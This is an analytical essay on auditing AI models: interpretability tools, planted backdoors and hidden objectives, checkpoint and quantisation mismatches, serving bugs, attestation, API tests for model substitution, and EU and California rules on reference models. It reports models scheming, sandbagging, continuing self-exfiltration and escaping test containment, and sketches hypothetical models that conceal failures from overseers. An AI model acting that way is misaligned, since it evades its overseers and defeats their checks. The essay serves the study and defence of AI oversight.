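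Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are also approximations, and they leave error terms that nobody can interpret. The difference between a tool for reading the network and a substitute model is therefore partly one of degree. This difference matters less than whether the auditor has checked the tool's results against the deployed model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a check with a rhyme. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed a description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the original model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about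 half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

In another experiment, a system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference to the model's state, it gave odd numbers more often. This shows that the state affects the answer. It does not prove that the original state was a belief about rewards because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the change might act like a new instruction. The experiment also seems not to work through Anthropic's public interface, where small differences in how the model runs may change the result. Auditors should therefore repeat such checks in the software that serves users.

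A tool's claim is well supported if it correctly predicts the effect of a change in the deployed model, or a fact that someone can check elsewhere, as with the faulty translations. The claim that Mythos Preview wanted to fool a grader is less well supported because nobody intervened on the model to test it. A claim about a distilled copy has even less support if nobody has tested it on the deployed model, because even the activations came from another network.

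### Can inspection show that deception is absent?

In 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda rejected an argument for relying on interpretability that he had once accepted. The argument is that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers its auditors want, but its internal computation would be much harder to fake. Nanda thinks interpretability also fails to meet the standard this argument sets for behavioural tests. Superposition makes networks hard to read, and every current tool has errors. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a network would be enough to rule it out.

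The experiments on planted flaws support this. The autoencoder at the later layer missed the common cause of the hidden objective, and no white-box tool found the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. They mention backdoors, whose triggers a verbalizer might miss but other techniques might detect. A verbalizer also writes hundreds of tokens about each token it examines, which makes it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to sample. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, but the 50 tokens that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled often missed the passage, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

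Nanda still sees uses for inspection. It can improve behavioural tests and supply evidence whose errors differ from theirs. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their errors are independent, only 4% of deceptive models will get past both. If the same models fool both, 20% will. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the errors overlap, but nobody can measure that on real deceptive models without a collection of known cases.

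This is a good argument against treating a clean inspection as proof. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that safety guarantees based on partial understanding may fail unexpectedly. But the argument isn't a reason to inspect a substitute instead, since an auditor can overlook something in a distilled copy too, and would still need the premise that findings about the copy also hold for the deployed network.

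### Does anyone need to look inside?

Another objection, from Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, is that the demand for inspection confuses evidence about how a system works with the authority to use it. Society licenses surgeons without a theory of how their brains reach decisions, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the licence.

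Konrad and colleagues would authorise an AI system for a particular use only if six conditions are met:

- The use is clearly limited.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors performance after release.
- A named party is accountable.
- People affected can appeal.
- The authority can withdraw permission.

Failure on any one of these would block approval, however good the rest of the evidence. Internal evidence can contribute, but they consider it unnecessary where outputs can be checked independently and insufficient where the other safeguards are missing. A network may not use information that inspection finds inside it. In a clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's activations revealed a hazard and how well its outputs dealt with it.

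Konrad and colleagues are right that many uses of a model don't require understanding its internals. A hospital that checks every transcription against the recording, for example, doesn't need a theory of the transcription model. Internal evidence matters more when a safety case claims that a model has no hidden objective. Konrad and colleagues note that models can recognise tests and deliberately underperform, and that internal evidence can provide distinctive information about objectives. A developer who wants to avoid inspection can make a control argument instead.

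Their argument does not support auditing a substitute model either. They want approval to apply to a specific deployment because the same model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. If one model's competence does not reliably carry over between similar tasks, an auditor has even less reason to assume that it carries over from one model to another.

### Testing tools on other models

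Other models have a legitimate role in testing the tools. Researchers can measure how often a tool detects the flaws in model organisms, and then use the tool on the deployed model. The auditor still needs a transfer premise, but it is now about the tool:

1. The tool detects flaws of a certain kind in model organisms.
2. If the deployed model had such a flaw, it would resemble the planted ones in the respects that the tool depends on.
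3. Therefore the tool would probably detect the flaw in the deployed model.

This improves on studying a substitute because the tool measures the deployed model. If it raises an alarm, the auditor can investigate that model directly. If it finds nothing, the strength of the evidence depends on the second step.

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much the value of a clean result can vary. If a tool detects a flaw with probability *h* and raises false alarms with probability *f*, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is sound by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*). Text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in models trained on documents with the milder concealment. With no false alarms, a clean result at that detection rate would multiply the odds by about 7.5. At 22.2%, the average rate for the hardest models, it would multiply them by only about 1.3. Nobody knows which group a real deceptive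 model would resemble.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because the agent knew there was something to find and a real auditor does not. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, while a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since a tool that works on one kind may fail on another.

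*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that deception probes only postpone the need to understand how a network deceives. Researchers can train a probe on a few examples without that understanding, and it can work surprisingly well on new examples. But to validate the probe, someone has to know which of the model's answers are deceptive, and when the deception is internal, people may not be able to tell from the text alone. The essay is less critical of probes for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because people can judge from the text whether the probe was right.

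Model organisms supply the missing labels because their makers know when they are lying. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes one that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions. It denies having a hidden goal, even under repeated questioning, unless the questioner gives a password. Researchers know these denials are false, so they can test whether a lie detector flags them. But a detector that catches this lie may miss one that a model learned to tell without anyone planting it.

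The tool may also have to work on a different version of the model from the one it was trained on. Anthropic usually trains its natural language autoencoders on early snapshots of a model and then uses them on later versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this seems to work well, but that they have not studied it carefully.

An auditor who has the deployed weights can plant flaws in copies of the deployed model and test the tool on them. This makes it easier to defend the premise that the tool's test results carry over to the deployed model. The copies should contain several kinds of flaw and be trained to different degrees to conceal them, and the people running the tool should not know which copies are flawed. Including unaltered copies would show how often the tool falsely reports a planted flaw. The resulting detection rates would apply to a network very similar to the deployed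 one, but only for the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.

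## Is the audited model the one that is running?

An auditor who inspects a developer's own weights may still be examining a substitute for the deployed model. The auditor draws conclusions about the file the developer provided, but users get answers from whatever the company's servers are running weeks or months later. To apply the audit to those answers, the auditor again needs the transfer premise that the running model matches the audited one in every respect that matters to the claim.

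The premise that the audited model is the one running is easier to defend than a premise about a distilled copy, because the audited and deployed models often have the same or nearly the same weights. In several recent cases, though, they differed enough to matter.

### Training that continues after the test

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of it for deception and sabotage. According to Anthropic's system card, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and Apollo advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed in the snapshot, which followed harmful system prompt instructions too readily. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, but based on similar scenarios, it believed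 that the finished model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

*More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published by Apollo Research in June 2025, later compared the snapshot with the released model on seven tasks in which a model can scheme, for example by deceiving its developers to protect a goal. When the prompt gave the model a goal without stressing it, or gave no goal at all, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When the prompt said that nothing but the goal mattered, the released model schemed less on four tasks and more on three, with no significant difference overall. Anthropic's belief was therefore partly right. Apollo says it is still unsure whether its advice was adequate or overcautious.

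Another flaw was that if Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic trained against this only very late, and says the behaviour is still largely present in the final model. An auditor who had seen only the snapshot could not have known which of its flaws later training would reduce.

Lee and colleagues' relearning tests showed that a short period of extra training can restore a suppressed skill. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a customer after the audit could therefore bring back a skill the auditor thought was gone.

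Testing before the end of training is still common. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists tests of "near-final" checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March, and describes the GPT-5.3-Codex checkpoint as representative of the released model. That may well be true, but it is a premise needed to transfer the results from the checkpoint to the released model. The obvious check is to repeat at least some of the tests on the final weights.

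### One name, several models

A model's name is not enough to identify the weights that an audit covered. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 without renaming it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive called the change "not a huge" one, but if an audit report gave only the model's name, readers could not tell whether the tests came before or after the update.

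In the best-known mix-up of this kind, a public ranking scored a different version of a model from the one people could download. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2025) quotes the announcement, which attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and LMArena's statement that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. LMArena then ranked the downloadable version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

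The ranking measured popularity, not safety, but a safety test could go wrong in the same way. A developer might submit a cautious version for testing and release one that refuses less often, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### The same weights in different arithmetic

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. In the simplest scheme, an 8-bit weight between −1 and 1 can take 256 evenly spaced values, so rounding changes it by at most about 0.004. A 4-bit weight can take only 16, so rounding can change it by up to about 0.067.

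Many companies that host open models run them with reduced-precision weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) collected details of 37 services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Fifteen listed 8-bit weights and eight listed 4-bit weights, while others listed 16-bit weights or gave no figure. An audit of the original 16-bit file would therefore not cover the exact model that many of these services run.

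Ordinary benchmark scores often change little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five older open models with their 8-bit versions.

| Model and test | Original | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 62.3% |
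| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 15.2% |

The smaller model lost about a quarter of its score on the hardest of these tests and almost nothing on general knowledge. A good average on one test is therefore weak evidence that compression did no harm elsewhere. The study's benchmarks don't measure refusals or deception, and Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation or fine-tuning might inadvertently affect safety. The effect could be small, but an auditor has to measure it on the compressed model. Someone could also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well until it is compressed.

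### Faults in the serving software

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. His reply is a good answer to the suspicion that someone had swapped the weights, but it fully answers the complaint only if the software also works properly on every server.

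In August and September 2025 it did not. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account. Anthropic was by then running Claude on three kinds of chip, and three faults overlapped:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
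- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, an unofficial condensed copy of Anthropic's account, adds that the routing error began on 5 August, at first affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. It also says that Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

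The compiler bug is the most instructive for an auditor. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it could exclude the most probable next token, and that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Users complained about poor answers, not dangerous ones. But if a model gives a probability of 95% to a token that begins a refusal, and the software drops that token, the next token has to come from the remaining 5%, which may include the start of a harmful answer. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the fault, because they are the same as in the audit.

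Aviation engineers handle the same difficulty by testing the converted model on the hardware that will fly. The equivalent for a language model is to keep repeating some of the audit's tests through the servers that answer users, on each kind of chip.

### Prompts and routing

The model can also run correctly while the system around it changes. In spring 2026 users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the reports to three changes in the product:

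1. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning again and again in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
3. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to write less. It removed the line on 20 April.

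The new line in Claude Code's system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the change did not affect its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. A finding about the model could therefore have remained true after a finding about Claude Code no longer was. Anthropic now runs a wide set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. That seems a sensible minimum for safety claims about a system too.

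Some systems switch models on purpose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated checks examine every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a request looks like risky cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Some biology requests to Opus 5.5 also go to Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch, and the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes it back. API customers get automatic switching only if they set it up.

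This is a reasonable safeguard, but it complicates the audit. An auditor who tests only Opus 5.5 learns little about how the service answers flagged biology questions, because another model answers them. A safety case for the whole service would have to cover both models and the checks that determine which one answers, and the case for the API might be different.

Users can't always confirm which model answered. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, an August 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, some users complained that a smaller model was answering under the larger one's label. A reply in the thread said that account activity can temporarily limit access to certain models, but did not confirm that any label was wrong.

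### Models that learn in use

So far, the running model has differed from the audited one only when the developer did something to cause it. A model that learned from its users would change without any action by the developer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) calls this continual learning and distinguishes it from memory features, which store notes about a user but do not change the model's weights. In January 2026, when the essay appeared, frontier models did not yet learn this way.

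The essay describes a hypothetical programming assistant that updates its weights according to what satisfies its users. Sometimes it refuses a security question, and the user protests that the work is legitimate. Most of these users are telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to give in when someone protests. Nobody has attacked it, but after six months the original test of its refusals no longer describes the deployed model.

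One remedy in the essay is to limit drift and re-evaluate the model whenever it moves too far from its audited state. But it is hard to choose a measure of that distance. A comparison of answers on ordinary prompts could show no change even if the model had acquired a backdoor. A comparison of weights would detect every update, but a small change in weights can affect behaviour much more than a large one. The essay also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still in place. That would be more informative, but someone would first have to find those mechanisms, and the essay concedes that the tools for tracking them do not exist yet.

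### Fingerprints of the weights

The simplest way to tie an audit to a particular file is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, such as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same string. The auditor calculates the hash of the audited file and publishes it, which does not disclose the weights. Anyone with access to the file on the server can later calculate its hash and check whether the two match.

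Hashing the weights takes little time even for the largest models. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. A computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second will finish in about 17 minutes, and several computers can share the work.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the server loaded that file or used it for a given answer. The hashes would have matched throughout the compiler fault of 2025. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because correcting one weight harmlessly and replacing the whole model both produce a completely different hash. For a quantised model, the auditor needs a separate hash of the compressed file and a reason to think that the audit applies to the compressed model.

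### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can fill part of the gap between the file and the server. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the server's owner cannot secretly read or alter. Attestation works roughly like this:

1. The chip calculates hashes of the software, and the software or the chip does the same for the weights as they load.
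2. The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The auditor or user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the audit.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slows Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second, down just under 3% from 971 without protection. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15%, and the wait for the first token grew by 9–16%. That slowdown would probably be acceptable for a busy service. But this was a small model on one chip, and a frontier model runs on many chips that would have to protect the data passing between them, so the slowdown may be different.

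Attestation is the strongest of the practical methods because it covers the software as well as the weights. It requires the auditor to trust the company that made the chip instead of the company that runs the service. Providers have to agree to offer it, and Cai and colleagues point out that the hash of the serving software is of little use unless someone can examine that software. If the audited software contains a bug, the deployed software will pass attestation with the same bug. If a router outside the protected area sends some requests to an ordinary server, users will notice only if their own software checks for a valid attestation with every answer.

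### Proofs that a given model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. Along with an answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running the committed weights on the user's prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the chip.

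This is the link between the model and the answer that a hash leaves out. But Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large language models as substantial and concentrate on methods that are practical today.

Spot checks could reduce the number of proofs needed. The provider would commit to all its answers, and the auditor would then pick some at random for the provider to prove. As with tests for harmful answers, a few hundred checks would probably expose a provider that used another model for 1% of its answers, but not one that did so for one request in a million.

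Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, but language models don't, so the provider may have to prove a rounded version of the calculation. The auditor would then need evidence that the rounded model behaves like the one that serves users, unless the provider serves the rounded version.

### Testing through the API

If a provider offers neither attestation nor proofs, outsiders can still compare its answers with what the claimed model would be expected to write. When Cai and colleagues removed all deliberate randomness and sent 100 prompts to several services, the text never exactly matched what the same models wrote on the researchers' own computers, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A test therefore can't rely on exact matches and has to distinguish a different model from ordinary variation in how companies run the same one.

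API-TAIL does this by asking how surprising each answer is to the claimed model. The tester runs that model on the returned text and records, at each token *t*, the surprise *s_t*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The model's own probabilities also determine the average surprise to expect, *H_t*, and its variance, σ_t². The score for an answer is

*z* = Σ(*s_t* − *H_t*) / √(Σσ_t²)

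An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero. If the provider uses an unusual setting, such as more randomness, all the scores shift together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if that count is higher than the claimed model produces under a range of legitimate settings. For 200 answers, the limit on this count was between five and eight.

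Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 services with no known irregularities, and its false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. They then simulated a dishonest provider that answers 10% of requests with another model. The table shows how often 200 requests exposed the swap when the provider claimed to be serving Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model behind 10% of the answers | Short answers | Long answers |
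|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another company's) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller, same family) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (same family, different design) | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

One audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes up to eight minutes on one chip. But the test catches a substitute less often the more closely it resembles the claimed model, so it is least likely to catch a slightly older checkpoint or a version with some extra fine-tuning.

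Compression is hard to detect as well. Services with 4-bit weights nearly always passed API-TAIL on short answers. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8-bit models from the originals by their text, and these did no better than guessing. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three statistical tests could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) is more hopeful and finds that some prompts do expose a 4-bit model, though which ones depends on the model. It estimates the number of prompts needed as

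*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

where ε is the share of answers that come from the substitute, *q* is the chance that such an answer gives it away, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing it. If ε is 10%, *q* is 20% and δ is 5%, the tester needs about 150 prompts. If only one substitute answer in a thousand gives it away, the tester needs about 30,000.

Newer tests examine a model's actions instead of its prose. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by the tools it calls in set situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of checkpoints tested. This approach may help when a provider's system prompt changes the model's writing style.

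A dishonest provider can evade these tests by recognising likely test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by sending ordinary-looking prompts from ordinary accounts. Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each token, would give testers stronger evidence, but Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that several providers did not return them.

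API-TAIL also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model, but an auditor with white-box access can. The auditor could collect answers through the public service, without telling the provider which account they were using, and score them with the audited weights in the developer's secure environment.

### The right model can still be unsafe

None of these methods tests whether a model is safe. If the audited weights contain a backdoor that the auditor missed, the hash will still match, the hardware will still sign it, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm that the backdoored model produced the answer. Even perfect evidence of which model was running would not have exposed any of the implanted behaviours that the tools missed on AuditBench.

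A mismatch is not evidence of danger either. When API-TAIL audited a service that openly adds its own system prompt, it raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Fixing the compiler bug would have improved Anthropic's service, but it would also have changed the hash of the serving software. After a mismatch, the auditor has to find out what changed and repeat the tests whose results it could affect. A new system prompt calls for new tests of the system's behaviour, but results from inspecting the weights can still be used if the weights are the same. After further training, the auditor can't assume that either kind of result still holds.

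## When do rules and published safety cases accept evidence from another model?

Repeating every test after every change to a model would be slow and expensive, so regulators and developers sometimes accept results from another model. This is reasonable for some claims, because another model can provide better evidence than the deployed one.

### Testing a stronger model

Suppose a deployed model scores 3% on tasks that measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have much of it and refuse to answer. The developer tests a "helpful-only" version, which rarely refuses, and that version scores 20%. If the developer treats 50% as the danger level, the 20% score is more reassuring than the 3% score, because refusals can't explain why it falls below 50%.

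This is an a fortiori argument: if a stronger model cannot do something, a weaker one can't either. Let *C*(*M*) be the best performance that anyone could get from model *M* on the dangerous tasks, using any prompts, tools or extra training that the claim covers. The argument is then:

1. *C*(substitute) is below the danger level.
2. *C*(deployed model) ≤ *C*(substitute).
3. Therefore *C*(deployed model) is below the danger level.

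Step 2, the transfer premise, requires only that, in every respect that matters to the task, the substitute is at least as capable as the model it stands in for. The two models can give different answers and compute them differently. Simplified networks in formal verification similarly only have to err on the safe side, but a verification tool uses the weights to prove that they do, while a developer has to support step 2 with evidence.

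OpenAI's August 2025 model card for gpt-oss includes evidence from a modified version of the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights of gpt-oss-120b could train away its refusals, so before publishing them OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both areas. This result is much better evidence about the published weights than the ordinary version's scores would be. It still depends on OpenAI's trainers being at least as skilled as later attackers, who have plenty of time to improve because nobody can recall published weights.

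Step 2 can fail in several ways:

- Removing refusals may take extra training, which can damage other skills.
- The helpful-only version may come from an earlier checkpoint and lack skills that the deployed model gained later.
- A larger model from the same family may be better on average but worse at the skill that matters. Suppose it scores 85% on chemistry and 60% on laboratory troubleshooting, while a smaller, specialised model scores 70% and 75%. If the dangerous task depends on troubleshooting, the larger model's failure is weak evidence about the smaller one.
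- The deployed model may have better scaffolding, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results with the same weights.

A developer can check for some of these problems by giving both models harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as working out why an ordinary biology experiment failed. The deployed model is unlikely to refuse these, so if it does better than the helpful-only version, step 2 is in doubt.

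Evidence from a teacher can't always replace evidence from its distilled student in this kind of argument, even though the teacher is usually more capable. The student's starting weights may already contain a skill that the teacher lacks, as they did with Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

Step 1 also needs support. A test score is only a lower bound on *C*(substitute), and a helpful-only version could deliberately underperform, since training a model not to refuse does not make it honest.

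The argument also covers only what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The deployed model may have acquired a hidden objective during its safety training even if the helpful-only version has none. A version with its refusals removed may also misbehave in ways the deployed model would not.

That makes such versions risky to test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that it could fully test cyber risks, so a developer that uses this method also needs strong containment.

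### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code written by independent experts. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to 10 July 2025, includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, and lists no amendments.

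The code's chapter on safety and security contains a formal rule about evidence from other models. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

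- It was on the market before the code's publication, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another developer's model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. An open model might, but published weights alone may not be enough, because a full assessment can also require information about how the model was trained.

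The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, up-to-date "light-weight benchmarks", the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
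- The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it does not know about the reference model. If it meets all these conditions, several duties no longer apply.

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
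| Have independent outside evaluators test the model before release | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report on a leading model every six months | The model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified |
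| Publish a summary of the report, where one is needed to deal with the risks | The model is similarly safe |

The company still has to evaluate the model itself, and its report to the AI Office must explain how both models meet the criteria. The checks that the rule removes are therefore mostly external.

The rule makes sense for dangerous capabilities because if a reference model cannot help a novice make a weapon, a new model that is no better at any relevant skill probably can't either. It also frees evaluators to work on more dangerous models. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which would be a long time to spend on every minor update.

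There may be little evidence about the reference model itself, though. A model on the market before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without a full assessment under the code. The code does not specify whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up. If five successive models each gain 2 points on a benchmark, the fifth would score 10 points above the original, even if each gain looked negligible.

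Another part of the code makes more convincing use of a different model. A company doesn't have to follow the code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the weaker model would gain thieves little, because they could use the downloadable one instead. The two models need not resemble each other. But the company should compare them on dangerous skills in particular, because a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one of them.

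### Would the rule catch a hidden objective?

Suppose a company fully assesses model A, finds it acceptable, and then trains it further on customer service conversations to produce model B. An error in the training rewards B for hiding its mistakes, and B develops a general habit of concealing failures from the people who oversee it. B's benchmark scores are the same as A's.

B could meet all the conditions. The company already had a scenario in which a model deceives its overseers, so it foresees no materially different scenario for B. B's scores are no higher than A's. The company knows of no relevant difference in B's tendencies, because B conceals the difference that matters. Independent evaluators might have found the problem, but the company no longer has to bring them in.

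The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about whether the model has a hidden objective. Suppose a model without one would match its reference 90% of the time, and a model with one 85% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the model has no hidden objective by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. If the model deliberately underperforms, the test is misleading, because a lower score counts in its favour.

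The code partly protects against this. Samwald and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Companies must use testing methods that minimise this risk, and their evaluation teams should have access to activations and to versions with minimal safeguards where appropriate. A company that used this access to search B for hidden objectives would have evidence about B itself. But the comparison rule requires only benchmark scores and an absence of known differences, so a company could meet it without that search.

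A sensible change would be to keep the exemption for dangerous capabilities but drop it for risks that depend on a model's goals. For those risks, the company would have to repeat its alignment audit on the new weights, and outside evaluators would keep their access. Each risk is already assessed separately under the code, so this change would not require a new structure.

The code accepts evidence of risk from another model more readily than evidence of safety, which seems right because a flaw's presence is easier to show than its absence. The code lists a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a company's report. But if a reference model loses its status, the company has up to six months to find another or to fulfil the duties it had skipped. That is a long time to keep relying on the comparison if the model lost its status because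 of a hidden objective.

Whether anyone checks these comparisons depends on enforcement, which has only just begun. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several organisations and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. These declarations include a company's judgement that its new model is similarly safe.

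### New and modified models in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In that report, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

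SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's "similarly safe model", so a large developer cannot skip the report by showing that its new model resembles an old one. But the law does not require outside evaluation or specify which version of a model the evidence must come from. A developer could report results from a near-final checkpoint without breaking the reporting requirement, provided that its statements were not misleading.

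The law also largely lets developers decide what "substantially modified" means. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification requires a new report. A good policy would list specific triggers, such as any further training that changes how a model responds to oversight. If a developer looked only at benchmark scores, model B would not need a new report.

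Distilled copies could fall outside SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning of the same model. A small student model may take far less computing power to train than its teacher, so it might not count as a frontier model even if it inherited a flaw from one.

The same company often has to satisfy both sets of rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers frontier models as defined by the California law and models with systemic risk as defined by the EU's. It applies to models that outsiders can use and, in some cases, to those that only staff use, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

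### Anthropic's sketches and sabotage reports

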